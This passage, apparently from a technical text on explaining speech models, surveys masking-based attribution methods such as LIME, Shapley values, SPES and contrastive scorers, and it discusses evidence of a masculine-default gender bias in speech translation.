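With two cue words there are four possible copies. If they all count equally, LIME gives each cue a score of 0.4 and sets w_0 to 0.3. The fitted sum for the unaltered recording is then 1.1, which is too high for a probability, because a weighted sum can't represent the fact that either word is enough. The scores also depend on π. If each copy missing one cue counts half as much as the original, and the copy missing both counts a tenth, each cue's score falls to 0.16.

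Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the segments are the players and the class score is the winnings. We start with everything silent, bring the segments back one at a time in a random order, and note how much the score rises as each one returns. A segment's Shapley value is its average rise over all possible orders. In the example, whichever cue returns first raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.9, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each gets (0.8 + 0)/2 = 0.4. In general,

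φ_i = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [|S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where N is the set of all d segments and v(S) is the class score when only the segments in S are audible. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the segments in S return before segment i.

Shapley values, like Integrated Gradients attributions, add up to the difference between the score for the full recording and the score for the silent one. Shapley proved that no other formula has this property while also giving equal values to interchangeable players, zero to players who never change the result, and values that add up when two games are combined. But the values can be the same whether the network needs both cue words or either one is enough. If it needed both, the first word restored would add nothing and the second would add 0.8, so each would again get 0.4. Leave-one-out is worth computing alongside the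 Shapley values because it distinguishes the two cases, giving each word 0 if either is enough and 0.8 if both are needed.

Exact Shapley values need the class score for every subset of segments. That is 32 runs for five words, but 2¹⁰⁰ for a ten-second clip cut into 100-millisecond pieces. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, got around the exponential cost by sampling, and a common estimator today averages over a limited number of random orders. Another estimator, KernelSHAP, fits the same weighted sum as LIME. Sarpong and Commey give the weight that it assigns to a copy with s of its d segments audible:

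π(s) = (d − 1) / [C(d, s) · s · (d − s)]

C(d, s) is the number of ways to choose s segments out of d. With five segments, copies with one or four audible segments get a weight of 0.2, and copies with two or three get 0.067. The fit must also match the network's output exactly when all segments or none are audible. Over the full set of masks, these weights make the fitted scores equal to the Shapley values, so much of the difference between LIME and SHAP is in how they weight the masked copies.

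### Words in spoken commands

In *Explaining Speech Classification Models via Word-Level Audio Segments and Paralinguistic Features*, Pastor, Koudounas and colleagues (2024) chose whole words as segments because most people find explanations based on spectrograms or phonemes hard to use. They located each word with WhisperX, a program that transcribes a recording and finds where every word begins and ends. To mask a word, they set its samples to zero, which keeps the recording the same length. They computed both leave-one-out and LIME scores, using 1,000 masked copies of each recording for LIME.

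They explained networks for three datasets. Fluent Speech Commands has 3,793 test recordings of English commands to a home assistant, and the network predicts an action, an object and a location for each. ITALIC has 1,441 test recordings of Italian commands with 60 possible intents. They also used 942 utterances from IEMOCAP, a collection of acted emotional dialogues. The explained networks were wav2vec 2.0 for the English datasets and XLS-R, a multilingual model, for the Italian one. WhisperX's word error rate was 1.7% on Fluent Speech Commands, 7.5% on ITALIC and 15.8% on IEMOCAP, so the word-level scores for IEMOCAP are based on the least accurate transcripts.

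For the command "Turn up the bedroom heat", the network correctly chose "increase", "heat" and "bedroom". The words received these scores:

| Answer | "Turn" | "up" | "the" | "bedroom" | "heat" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Action: increase | 0.250 | 0.545 | 0.260 | 0.139 | 0.021 |
| Object: heat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.014 | 0.550 |
| Location: bedroom | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.087 | 0.997 | 0.323 |

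The highest score in each row belongs to the word a person would pick, but some of the other scores are harder to explain. "The" scores slightly higher than "turn" for the action, and "heat" has a sizeable effect on the location. Speech sounds often run across word boundaries, so silencing one word may damage its neighbour, or the network may be responding to the gap, and the scores don't show which. The location scores add up to about 1.4, but a probability can't fall by more than 1, so they aren't shares of the decision.

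Averaging a word's scores over the whole test set turns these local explanations into a global one, which can help with debugging. The network rightly associated the spoken word "pause" with the action "deactivate", but also with "decrease", which looks like a learned mistake.

Pastor and colleagues tested faithfulness in two ways. First, they masked the highest-scoring words and averaged the fall in probability. Depending on the task, the average fall was 0.48 to 0.72 for LIME and 0.47 to 0.69 for leave-one-out, compared with 0.19 to 0.33 for random scores. Then they kept only the highest-scoring words, where a smaller fall is better. The average fall was 0.05 to 0.26 for LIME, 0.06 to 0.31 for leave-one-out and 0.34 to 0.56 for random scores. LIME did better than leave-one-out in most comparisons, but usually only slightly. Leave-one-out should have done much worse if pairs of words that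 could each decide the answer were common in these recordings.

Both tests silence words, as the explanations do, which the researchers acknowledge. The results show that the scores predict the effect of silencing more words, but not that silence is a fair substitute for a missing word.

The researchers also recruited 35 people from university courses and laboratories who had some knowledge of machine learning. All of them preferred the explanations to random scores. On a scale from 1 to 4, they rated the plausibility of the English explanations 3.13 on average and the Italian ones 3.37. However, a faithful explanation of a network that relied on the word "the" would probably have received a low rating.

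### Pitch, speed, echo and noise

Words are of little help when the answer depends on how someone speaks. Pastor and colleagues therefore also altered the whole recording, one property at a time. The score of a property p is the average fall in the answer's probability over a set of altered copies X_p:

r(x, p) = (1/|X_p|) · Σ_{x̃ ∈ X_p} [f(x) − f(x̃)]

They shortened or lengthened the recording by up to 45% in steps of 5%, and raised or lowered the pitch by up to five semitones in half-semitone steps. They added white noise at eleven levels, from barely audible to almost as strong as the speech, and simulated the echo of five rooms between three and seven metres across. The table gives the scores for "Turn up the bedroom heat" and the averages over the whole Fluent Speech Commands test set.

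| Alteration | "increase" | "heat" | "bedroom" | All actions | All objects | All locations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faster | 0.19 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Slower | 0.04 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Lower pitch | 0.04 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Higher pitch | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Echo | 0.56 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Noise | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.21 |

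Noise had the largest average effect on all three parts of the command. But each average depends on the strengths the researchers chose, and milder noise would have produced a lower score. Eight of the eleven noise levels were below a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 decibels, the ratio at which speech has ten times the power of the noise. The results at each strength are more informative. For the bedroom command, pitch shifts changed the network's answers only at three semitones or more, and noise began to have an effect at 10 decibels, first on the location.

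Unlike a word's score, which shows that the network used the word, a high score for noise shows that noise disrupts the network. The original recording may have contained no noise for the network to use.

The emotion examples come closer to identifying a cue. An actor said "It's really romantic" cheerfully, while laughing, and the network gave "happy" a probability of 0.95. "Really" scored highest among the words, at only 0.24, while lowering the pitch scored 0.82. For "What am I gonna do, huh?", which the network classified as "sad", no word scored above 0.20, but speeding up the recording scored 0.97 and slowing it down scored 0.81. On average, over 50 recordings of each emotion, "happy" was sensitive to pitch and speed, and "sad" mainly to speed.

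In the "happy" example, lowering the pitch by just half a semitone, from 220 to about 214 Hz for an average woman's voice, cut the probability from 0.95 to 0.33. Such a small change should hardly affect how happy someone sounds, so the network may have reacted to traces left by the pitch-shifting software. Running the recording through the same software with no net change in pitch would help test this. The software also scales every frequency, including the formants, so the result does not resolve the question that AudioMNIST raised about pitch and formants. Findings from one set of actors also may not apply to other speech. Hjuler, Clemmensen and Das (2025), in *Exploring Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Speech Emotion Recognition with Distribution-Shift*, found that LIME explanations of emotion networks were more consistent across models than across datasets.

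Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hear What They Expect*, used a more targeted alteration. They asked two language models that accept sound, Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen3-Omni, whether clips from English sitcoms and Mandarin stand-up comedy were sarcastic. The models often mistook sincere clips for sarcastic ones. These clips had higher pitch and more frequent or irregular pauses than the sincere clips the models judged correctly. The sarcastic clips did not share this pattern, and those in English tended to have lower pitch.

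To test whether pitch and pauses caused the errors, the researchers raised the pitch by 8.8% and lengthened the existing pauses in other sincere clips that the models had judged correctly. They kept the changes within the range of the clips that had fooled the models without alteration. The models then labelled 34% to 61% of the English clips and 19% to 41% of the Mandarin clips as sarcastic. The highest figure came from Qwen3-Omni when it received a transcript and audio with everything above 300 Hz removed. The same alterations changed 5% to 17% of the answers from a third model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview.

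Chen and colleagues started from clips that the models had classified correctly, so any disturbance could only have increased the errors. The reverse experiment makes it less likely that disturbance alone explains the result. When they moved the pitch and pauses of misclassified clips towards normal values, 30% to 56% of the answers became correct. Random damage is unlikely to correct so many answers, so pitch and pauses very probably do influence these models.

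### Sounds with known positions

None of the word-level experiments had an independent record of where the evidence was. Wu, Bell and Rajan (2023), in *Can We Trust Explainable AI Methods on ASR?*, turned to phonemes because TIMIT, an older collection of American English speech, has every phoneme's position marked by hand. They used one sentence that all 630 TIMIT speakers read aloud, and a phoneme recogniser built with Kaldi, a standard speech toolkit. For each phoneme in the output, LIME silenced random segments and recorded a 1 if the phoneme stayed in its place in the transcript and a 0 if it didn't. Wu, Bell and Rajan then checked how often the phoneme's marked position was among LIME's highest-ranked segments.

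Three versions of the masking were compared. The first silenced random segments anywhere in the sentence, using TIMIT's segment boundaries. The second silenced segments only within a short window, which moved along the sentence from copy to copy. The third also used a window but cut the recording into equal 70-millisecond pieces, close to the 78-millisecond average of TIMIT's segments.

| Version of LIME | Marked position ranked first | In the top three | In the top five |
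| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Segments anywhere | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Segments within a window | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| 70 ms pieces within a window | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

Random rankings put the marked position first at most 3% of the time. The window helped because a phoneme in the output depends mainly on the sound at and just around that point. When LIME silences segments all over the sentence, most of them don't affect the phoneme, and the fit has to pick out the few that do from dozens of others. With a window, LIME silences only a handful of neighbouring segments, so if the phoneme disappears, one of them must be the cause. This advantage would shrink for a recogniser that draws on distant context.

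Part of the third version's lead comes from the scoring. Nearly 40% of the marked phonemes span more than one 70-millisecond piece, usually two, and Wu and colleagues counted a success if any of those pieces ranked high enough. Random rankings gained little from this rule, so lucky guesses can't explain the jump from 0.49 to 0.86. But if LIME ranked a neighbouring sound first, the piece containing it might well overlap the right phoneme too.

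The test also assumes that the recogniser identifies each phoneme from the sound at its marked position, which may not be true. In one common error, the recogniser misclassified the vowel at the sixth position in the sentence as another vowel. For women's recordings, the seventh, eighth and ninth segments most often ranked highest in explanations of that error. If these later sounds caused the error, the explanations were correct, but a test based on marked positions would have counted them as failures.

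Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, used longer targets. One of their networks, built on wav2vec 2.0, detects whether a sentence contains the word "little". They divided each recording into 100-millisecond segments, made 3,000 masked copies and fitted three kinds of model to the network's outputs: a weighted sum as in LIME, a version of KernelSHAP, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees. For recordings where the network correctly detected the word, all three ranked nearly every segment inside "little" above nearly every segment outside it.

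The differences between the three were larger for music, drums, barking dogs and general speech, and the random forest did best each time. Decision trees can represent the rule "either segment is enough", which a weighted sum can't. But a random forest's importance scores have no sign, so they don't show whether a segment counted for or against the answer.

The researchers then planted a false cue, as Vielhaben and colleagues had done with noise, by adding a cough to every "happy" recording in the IEMOCAP training data. They trained an emotion network on the altered data. Explanations from the random forest scored 0.92 for locating the cough, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one example, a network trained on the original recordings gave most weight to the word "great" and a little to the cough, which was probably rare in its training data.

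### Half-second windows in audio-language models

*TRACE* (Morais, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applied Shapley values to five language models that accept sound, including Qwen3-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3. The researchers assembled 1,000 ten-second scenes from recordings of everyday sounds, such as a dog or a slamming door, and asked four yes-or-no questions about each. The questions tested whether a sound occurred, what order sounds came in, or how many times one occurred. Another 3,000 altered scenes had one question each. The researchers placed every sound themselves, so they knew the right answers and where the evidence was in each scene.

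A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so explaining every possible output would take too much computation. *Investigating Modality Contribution in Audio LLMs for Music* (2025), by Morais and Fuentes, instead tracks only the logits of the tokens in the model's original answer as parts of the input are masked. For TRACE, the researchers tracked the logit of "yes" minus that of "no", divided the sound into 20 windows of 500 milliseconds and replaced masked windows with zeros. Exact Shapley values would need about a million runs per question. They allowed 200, enough for four or five random orders in which windows are removed one by one and then restored. At that rate, 7,000 questions still take 1.4 million runs per model.

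The models' accuracy on the original scenes ranged from 55% to 78%, but the share of attribution on the relevant sound varied only from 26% to 31%. The researchers call an answer "grounded" if the relevant sound received more attribution per second than the clip as a whole. Between 67% and 73% of the wrong answers were grounded. The researchers conclude that the models usually find the evidence but often fail to interpret it.

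The comparison with all answers, right and wrong together, supports the idea that location isn't the main problem, since almost the same proportion of those, between 69% and 73%, were grounded. But this test is easy to pass. Everything except the sound events was quiet background noise, so a model that simply reacted more to events than to background would often pass. When the researchers made sounds overlap, the irrelevant ones received more attribution than the relevant one in every model.

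The altered scenes provide evidence that doesn't depend on the attributions. The models changed their answer 9% to 20% of the time when a change in background or loudness left the right answer the same. Even the most responsive model changed its answer in only 46% of the cases where the right answer did change, for example because two sounds had swapped places.

With so few random orders, the Shapley values for any single question are noisy, and Morais and colleagues sensibly draw conclusions only from averages over thousands of questions. With this little computation, their method can't reliably explain an individual answer. The scenes also contain environmental sounds rather than spoken sentences, and the evidence in a spoken sentence may be spread over many windows.

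### The length of the masked stretch

These studies masked stretches from 70 milliseconds to about half a second long. The length affects the scores because there is redundancy within words as well as between them. Suppose the word "bedroom" lasts 500 milliseconds and the network can recognise it from any four-fifths of its sound. Leave-one-out with 100-millisecond masks would give all five pieces a score of 0, while masking the whole word might give a score of 0.997. Someone who looked only at the short pieces could conclude that the network ignored the word.

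Longer stretches avoid this but make the explanation less precise. A 500-millisecond window holds about six phonemes of the average length in TIMIT, so we can't tell from its score whether the [s] or the vowel of "stop" mattered. Masking only words also leaves out the pauses between them, which Pastor and colleagues never masked because they assumed that pauses carry no meaning and so don't affect the classification. This is probably harmless for commands, but for sarcasm it would have hidden one of the two cues that misled the models.

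Masking can also target particular frequencies. Silencing a stretch of the waveform removes every frequency, while masking a block of the spectrogram can remove the hiss of an [s] and leave a low hum that sounds at the same time. Dividing the recording by frequency as well as time multiplies the number of segments, so stable scores need more runs. No segment length suits every purpose, but trying two or three on the same recording shows whether a conclusion depends on the choice.

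### What replaces the masked sound

When a stretch of sound is removed, something has to fill the time, and the network will respond to that too. García-Peguinho, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition*, measured this response on 1,100 clips, using three networks that recognise 527 kinds of sound. They first replaced entire clips. When they used zeros, a transformer called AST gave "silence" a probability of 0.61. When they replaced each frequency with its average strength over the clip, which produces a steady drone, AST's top answer was "mains hum" for 857 of the clips. With random noise, it was "white noise" for 969. None of these fillers is neutral, because the network has learned a category for each.

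Silence can also be evidence, as it is for fake-speech detectors. *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing* (2023) reports that masking the silent parts of recordings made several detectors better at classifying speech from datasets they had not trained on. Those detectors had evidently learned something about the silences in their training data. If we explained one of them by replacing words with silence, each masked copy would contain more silence, which the detector itself uses to classify speech.

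The best filler varies even among simpler tasks. Bolaños and colleagues located drum beats more accurately when they used noise, but zeros worked better for locating speech, music and dogs. They also dropped KernelSHAP's requirement that the fit match the network's score for a completely masked recording, because that requirement made the explanations considerably worse.

Filling only part of a recording can also raise the network's score for an answer that neither the recording nor the filler supports alone. García-Peguinho and colleagues treated the network's 527 logits as a point in space and drew a straight line from the point for the completely replaced clip to the point for the original. If masking only removed evidence, the points for partly masked clips would lie near this line. With only two logits, the line might run from (0, 0) to (4, 0). A half-masked clip at (2, 3) has moved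 2 units along the line and 3 units sideways, because mixing clip and filler has raised the second logit, which is 0 at both ends of the line. Across the networks and fillers, between 41% and 77% of the movement was sideways. LIME and SHAP can't detect this because they follow a single class score. Sideways movement doesn't prove that their scores for that class are wrong, but it does show that the network doesn't respond to partly masked sound simply as a weakened version of the original.

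If masked recordings are unlike the training data, a fall in the class score may reflect the unfamiliar input rather than lost evidence. This is less of a concern for networks trained on masked sound because, in principle, they should treat a gap as missing information. *MAM* (2020) describes a speech translation model trained on recordings with word-sized or phoneme-sized stretches masked. Developers of speech recognisers often use SpecAugment, which blanks out random bands of time and frequency during training.

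The evidence only partly supports this reply. García-Peguinho and colleagues compared two versions of one network that differed only in whether training included SpecAugment. With zeros as the filler, SpecAugment training reduced the variation in sideways movement between masked copies of a clip from 14.6 to 7.5. With average energy or noise as the filler, it made little difference. SpecAugment fills its gaps with zeros, so the network seems to have adapted to zeros rather than to missing sound in general. Even after this training, at least two-thirds of the movement was sideways. For wav2vec 2.0, the masking used in training is even less like the masking used in explanations. The model learns to fill in masked stretches during its first stage of training, but the mask covers its internal vectors, while an explanation puts zeros in the waveform.

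Another option is to fill the gap with sound that could plausibly have been there. Sarpong and Commey describe this as a conditional value function, in which the score for a set of audible segments is the network's average score over all realistic recordings that contain those segments. The masked copies would then resemble real speech, but a word's score would no longer reliably show how much the network relied on it. If nearly everyone in the data who says "Turn up the … heat" says "bedroom" in the gap, realistic fillers would nearly always put the word back, and "bedroom" would score close to zero even for a network that took the location from that word alone.

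## Explaining each word a recogniser outputs, and why not another word

When a network classifies spoken commands, we can silence one word and compare the class score before and after. In a recogniser that outputs text token by token, the same change can alter the whole transcript. Suppose someone asks "So what was the next step?" and we silence "so". The recogniser may now begin with "What", and every later token then depends on a different opening. If the probability of "step" falls, we can't tell whether the network relied on the sound of "so" or on the written word in the transcript.

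We can separate the effect of the audio on each token from the effect of the earlier text. To isolate the effect of the audio, we feed the decoder the tokens it originally output, change only the audio, and compare its probabilities for the next token. To isolate the effect of the text, we keep the audio fixed and blank out earlier tokens. Each token in the transcript then has two explanations, one in terms of sound and one in terms of text.

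A recogniser also chooses among thousands of tokens at every step. It usually uses beam search, which keeps several partial transcripts at once and finally selects the most probable one. A token ranked second at one step can therefore end up in the transcript, so changes among the lower-ranked tokens can also affect the output.

### Bubble Noise

An older method, Bubble Noise, scores each word only as right or wrong. Trinh and Mandel used it in *Directly comparing the listening strategies of humans and machines* to find out which parts of a sentence people and recognisers need to hear. They covered a sentence with noise, then reduced the noise in randomly placed ellipses, or "bubbles", up to 350 milliseconds wide, so that some speech remained audible there. They made 1,000 such mixtures of one sentence from a recorded meeting, with enough noise that the recogniser got most words right about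 half the time.

They then calculated, for each point of the spectrogram, the correlation between how audible the point was and whether the recogniser got a given word right:

c = [(m₁ − m₀) / s] · √(n₁ · n₀) / (n₁ + n₀)

Here n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of mixtures with the word right and wrong, m₁ and m₀ are the point's average audibility in each group, and s is the standard deviation of its audibility over all the mixtures. If the word was right in half of 1,000 mixtures, and a point's average audibility was 0.30 in those and 0.20 in the rest, with s = 0.25, the correlation would be 0.2. With 1,000 mixtures, even a correlation this small would almost never arise by chance.

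*Large scale evaluation of importance maps in automatic speech recognition* (2020) reports a deletion test of these maps on 100 sentences. The researchers added noise to the points ranked most important for a word and checked whether that word changed while the others stayed the same. Bubble Noise found important regions better than a baseline that marked the energy of the speech.

The maps are coarse, though. At its widest, a bubble spans four or five phonemes of average length, and its fixed shape can't follow a formant. Scoring words as right or wrong also ignores any change in probability too small to alter the transcript.

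### SPES

Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2024) developed SPES (Spectrogram Perturbation for Explainable Speech-to-text Generation), a finer method for networks that generate text token by token. They tested it on recorded talks, using an English recogniser with a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens and translators into German and Spanish with vocabularies of 16,000 each.

SPES first divides the spectrogram into patches. An image-processing algorithm groups neighbouring values with similar energy, so a patch can follow the band of a formant instead of cutting across it. SPES repeats this at three scales, with 400, 500 and 600 patches per second of sound. A second of the spectrogram holds about 8,000 values, so the average patch contains 20, 16 or 13. Long recordings would have too many combinations of patches to sample well, so SPES caps the number of patches at what a 7.5-second recording would get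 for recognition, or a 5-second one for translation. In recognition, a 30-second recording therefore has as many patches as a 7.5-second one, and they are four times as large on average.

Next, SPES makes 20,000 masked copies of the spectrogram, hiding each patch with a probability of one half. It replaces the hidden values with zeros, which represent the recording's average energy after normalisation. Fucci and colleagues argue that this keeps the copies close to the training data, because they trained the networks with SpecAugment, which also filled masked regions with zeros. The argument is only partly convincing, because SpecAugment masks whole bands of time or frequency, while SPES hides about half the spectrogram in small, scattered patches.

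SPES runs the network on each copy, with the original text held fixed, and measures how far the probabilities of all the tokens have moved. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

r = Σ_v p(v) · log[p(v) / p̃(v)]

where p(v) is the probability of token v for the full recording and p̃(v) its probability for the masked copy. Suppose there are only three tokens, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a mask swaps the last two. The top token's probability has not changed, so its drop is 0, but the KL divergence is 0.22.

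However, KL divergence is never negative, so it doesn't show the direction of a change. A mask that raises the top token's probability from 0.6 to 0.9 also gets a positive score. A bright region on a SPES map therefore marks sound that affects the choice of token, and that sound may be evidence against the token the network output.

The score of each value in the spectrogram is its average divergence over the copies that hid it:

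S = Σ_i r_i · (1 − M_i) / Σ_i (1 − M_i)

where M_i is 0 if copy i hid the value and 1 if it didn't. If four copies have divergences of 0.1, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.1, a patch missing from the second and third scores 0.6, while a patch missing from the first and third scores 0.4. Each copy also lacks about half of the other patches, so every patch gets some score, and SPES needs thousands of copies to average out their effects.

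For the text, SPES makes 2,000 further copies, leaving the audio intact and zeroing each earlier token's vector with a probability of 0.4. The researchers also tried masking sound and text together, but the deletion score for recognition fell from 94.5 to at best 83.7. They suggest that masking both together blurs the spectrogram map because a sentence has so few tokens.

The text maps are most useful for tokens that aren't spoken. When the German translator output a closing bracket, the highest-scoring earlier token was usually the opening bracket. The English recogniser's question marks often depended on the word "what". For punctuation, the spectrogram maps were diffuse, as we'd expect if the sound contributed little. Text maps could also help explain errors like the speaker names that early Whisper models invented, for which the recording contained no evidence.

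The two maps are less useful for judging whether sound or text mattered more. SPES first rescales each map to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then puts both on a common scale from 0 to 1. If masking the sound moved the probabilities a hundred times as much as masking the text, the first step would remove that difference. The common scale therefore compares how far each map's peaks stand out from that map's own average, although Fucci and colleagues treat it as a measure of relative importance.

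### Accuracy and cost

An error in one word can change the words after it, so Fucci and colleagues ran their deletion test on whole sentences. They removed the highest-scoring 5% of the spectrogram, then the next 5%, and so on. They tracked recognition with word error rate and translation with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. They also measured compactness by calculating how much of the map lay above a threshold and averaging over thresholds from 0 to 1. The table gives the areas under these curves.

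| Method | Recognition: deletion (higher is better) | Recognition: size (lower is better) | German translation: deletion (lower is better) | German translation: size (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SPES | 92.5 | 29.7 | 2.3 | 29.3 |
| SPES with a regular grid | 90.7 | 33.3 | 2.8 | 33.1 |
| SPES with the drop in the token's probability instead of KL divergence | 87.4 | 29.9 | 4.8 | 31.0 |
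| Masking single values | 71.4 | 47.9 | 8.8 | 48.5 |
| Bubble Noise | 65.0 | 36.9 | 10.9 | 43.9 |

The Spanish results followed the same pattern. Most of SPES's lead over masking single values seems to come from masking values in groups, because even a regular grid scored 90.7 on recognition. Making the patches follow the energy added less than two points, although it made the maps more compact. Using KL divergence added about five points.

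The comparison with Bubble Noise is uneven. Fucci and colleagues used KL divergence for Bubble Noise, which helped it, but gave it only 1,000 masked copies because each one takes much longer to make. Also limited to 1,000 copies, SPES scored 75.2 on recognition, or 79.7 with larger patches, so roughly half of its lead came from the number of copies. The deletion test also fills gaps with average energy, as SPES does, which may favour SPES over Bubble Noise. Still, for the same computing time, SPES is clearly the better choice.

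SPES takes much more computation than backward methods. It needs 22,000 masked copies of each recording, whereas Integrated Gradients needs a few hundred passes at most. The time for an explanation also grows with the square of the recording's length. This is one reason Fucci and colleagues tested networks with 113 million parameters instead of larger ones such as Whisper.

*Echoes of Phonetics* (2025) later used SPES to find the acoustic cues a recogniser relies on, and *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models* (2025) used it as a reference for judging attention weights.

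### Why this word rather than that one

Suppose an English speaker says "I was curious about that" and a speech translation network writes "curiosa", the feminine form of "curious" in Italian. A SPES map would probably highlight the sound of "curious", because without it the network might write neither "curiosa" nor the masculine "curioso". The map would then explain why the network chose that adjective, but not why it chose the feminine form.

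Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *The Unheard Alternative*, explain the choice between two words. They call the word that the network wrote the target, t, and the alternative the foil, f. They keep the patches and masks of SPES but replace KL divergence with a score for the pair. They compare three:

Base: p(t) − p̃(t)

Difference: [p(t) − p̃(t)] − [p(f) − p̃(f)]

Relative: p(t) / [p(t) + p(f)] − p̃(t) / [p̃(t) + p̃(f)]

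The base scorer does not use the foil. Researchers working on text usually use the difference scorer. To see how the scores differ, suppose that "curiosa" has a probability of 0.60 and "curioso" has a probability of 0.02, and that we try two masks.

| Hidden region | "curiosa" afterwards | "curioso" afterwards | Base | Difference | Relative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.06 | 0.002 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0 |
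| B | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.22 |

Hiding region A divides both probabilities by ten, so "curiosa" remains 30 times as probable as "curioso". Region A therefore helps the network recognise the adjective but not its gender. Hiding region B cuts the ratio from 30 to 3, so B contains evidence for the feminine form. Only the relative scorer ranks B above A; the base and difference scorers do the reverse. The difference scorer fails because the foil's probability starts at 0.02 and can't fall by more than that, so the score mostly reflects the large drop in the target's probability.

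For two single tokens, the relative score depends only on the difference between their logits, which Morais and colleagues tracked for "yes" and "no". The score therefore does not reflect the combined probability of the two words. A mask that left "curiosa" at a probability of 0.0006 and "curioso" at 0.0004 would score 0.37, more than region B, although the network would almost certainly output some other word.

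Many words consist of several tokens, and multiplying the tokens' probabilities can overestimate a word's probability when that word is the beginning of another. In one example, a network translating into Italian wrote "studentessa" (a female student) as "studente" followed by "ssa". The product was 0.899 for "studentessa" but 0.908 for the masculine "studente". The network nearly always continued "studente" with "ssa", so Conti and colleagues also multiply by the probability that the next token starts a new word. This lowered the probability of the masculine word to 0.004. The correction changed the order of target and foil in fewer than ten cases, but in those cases an explanation would have started from the wrong probabilities.

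### The speaker's gender in translation

Conti and colleagues tested the scorers on MuST-SHE, a benchmark drawn from TED talks. It marks English words that refer to the speaker and have no gender, such as "curious", and gives the correct and incorrect gendered forms in French, Italian and Spanish. In the main experiment, they explained a transformer's translations into French. They report 975 French terms, but their later study gives 355 for the same network and benchmark, so the sample size is uncertain.

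The difference scorer's maps had a correlation of 0.93 with the base scorer's, so comparing two words this way produced almost the same explanation as looking at one. The correlation for the relative scorer was 0.33.

A low correlation shows that the relative maps are different, but they could still be wrong. Conti and colleagues therefore deleted the highest-scoring parts of the spectrogram and measured coverage and flip rate. Coverage is the percentage of terms for which the network still outputs one of the two gendered forms. The flip rate is the percentage of those terms whose gender has changed. If the network still outputs "curiosa" or "curioso" in 40 of 100 cases that were originally feminine, and 28 of the 40 are now masculine, the coverage is 40% and the flip rate is 70%.

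Coverage fell below 20% after the researchers deleted 2% of the spectrogram using the difference scorer, but was still above 30% after they deleted 20% using the relative scorer. The relative scorer evidently finds regions that matter less for the word itself. These regions also affect gender, because deleting the top 5% changed more than 70% of the feminine forms still in coverage to masculine ones. The share of masculine forms that became feminine levelled off at about 30%.

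### Masculine forms as a default

Conti and colleagues hypothesise that this gap arises because the network writes masculine forms unless the recording contains evidence for a feminine one. If so, deleting parts of the recording would rarely turn a masculine form feminine. The training data had twice as many male speakers as female ones, which may have produced this default. But redundancy could also explain the low masculine flip rate, since deleting one of several masculine cues would leave the others in place.

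If the hypothesis is right, the feminine result is also weaker evidence for the map, because damaging any information about the speaker's voice could push the network back to the masculine form, even if the map had missed the most important region. Deleting random regions of the same size would show how much of the 70% is due to the map.

*Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (Conti, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) tested the hypothesis by removing the audio. The encoder's output was replaced with zeros, so the decoder had only the text it had already written. For French, the decoder alone gave the masculine form an average of 81% of the probability shared by the masculine and feminine forms. In 119 of the 152 cases where the full network wrote a feminine form, the decoder alone gave the masculine a higher probability, so the audio must have reversed the ranking. Of the 203 cases where the full network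 wrote a masculine form, the decoder alone gave the feminine a higher probability in only eight.

This supports the idea of a masculine default, although a row of zeros is an unusual input for the decoder. In the training data, the masculine form was more common for 130 of the 152 words that the network made feminine, so the default does not come simply from copying the most common form of each word.

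The later study also counted flips over all terms, including those that would have dropped out of coverage. For French, deleting between 1% and 20% of the spectrogram flipped 67% of feminine forms and 25% of masculine ones, so leaving out lost terms does not fully explain the gap. But if the model simply defaulted to the masculine, hardly any masculine forms would flip, so in the quarter that did, something in the recording probably favoured the masculine form.

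The gap was smaller for networks with a different encoder, the Conformer, where the French figures were 51% and 38%. Their decoders also had a weaker masculine preference, averaging 63% for French. The hypothesis predicts this pattern, but two types of network are too few to establish a relationship.

More evidence comes from networks that retain less information about the voice. In *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently*, Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict the speaker's gender from the vectors that reach the translating part of the network. They compared the transformer from the earlier studies with two newer systems that connect a speech encoder to a text translator. Guessing would score about 50. The figures are averages over the three languages.

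| Network | Probe score | Women's terms with feminine forms | Men's terms with masculine forms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier transformer | 95 | 79% | 92% |
| ZeroSwot | 61 | 51% | 75% |
| SeamlessM4T | 54 | 14% | 90% |

SeamlessM4T had the clearest masculine default. It wrote masculine forms for 86% of the women's terms and 90% of the men's, so the speaker's gender made hardly any difference. ZeroSwot's output varied more with the speaker's gender, with feminine forms for about half of the women's terms and a quarter of the men's. These results show that speech translators can have a masculine default. They don't show that such a default caused the low flip rate in the earlier transformer, because the systems differ in both training and design.

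### The feminine cue

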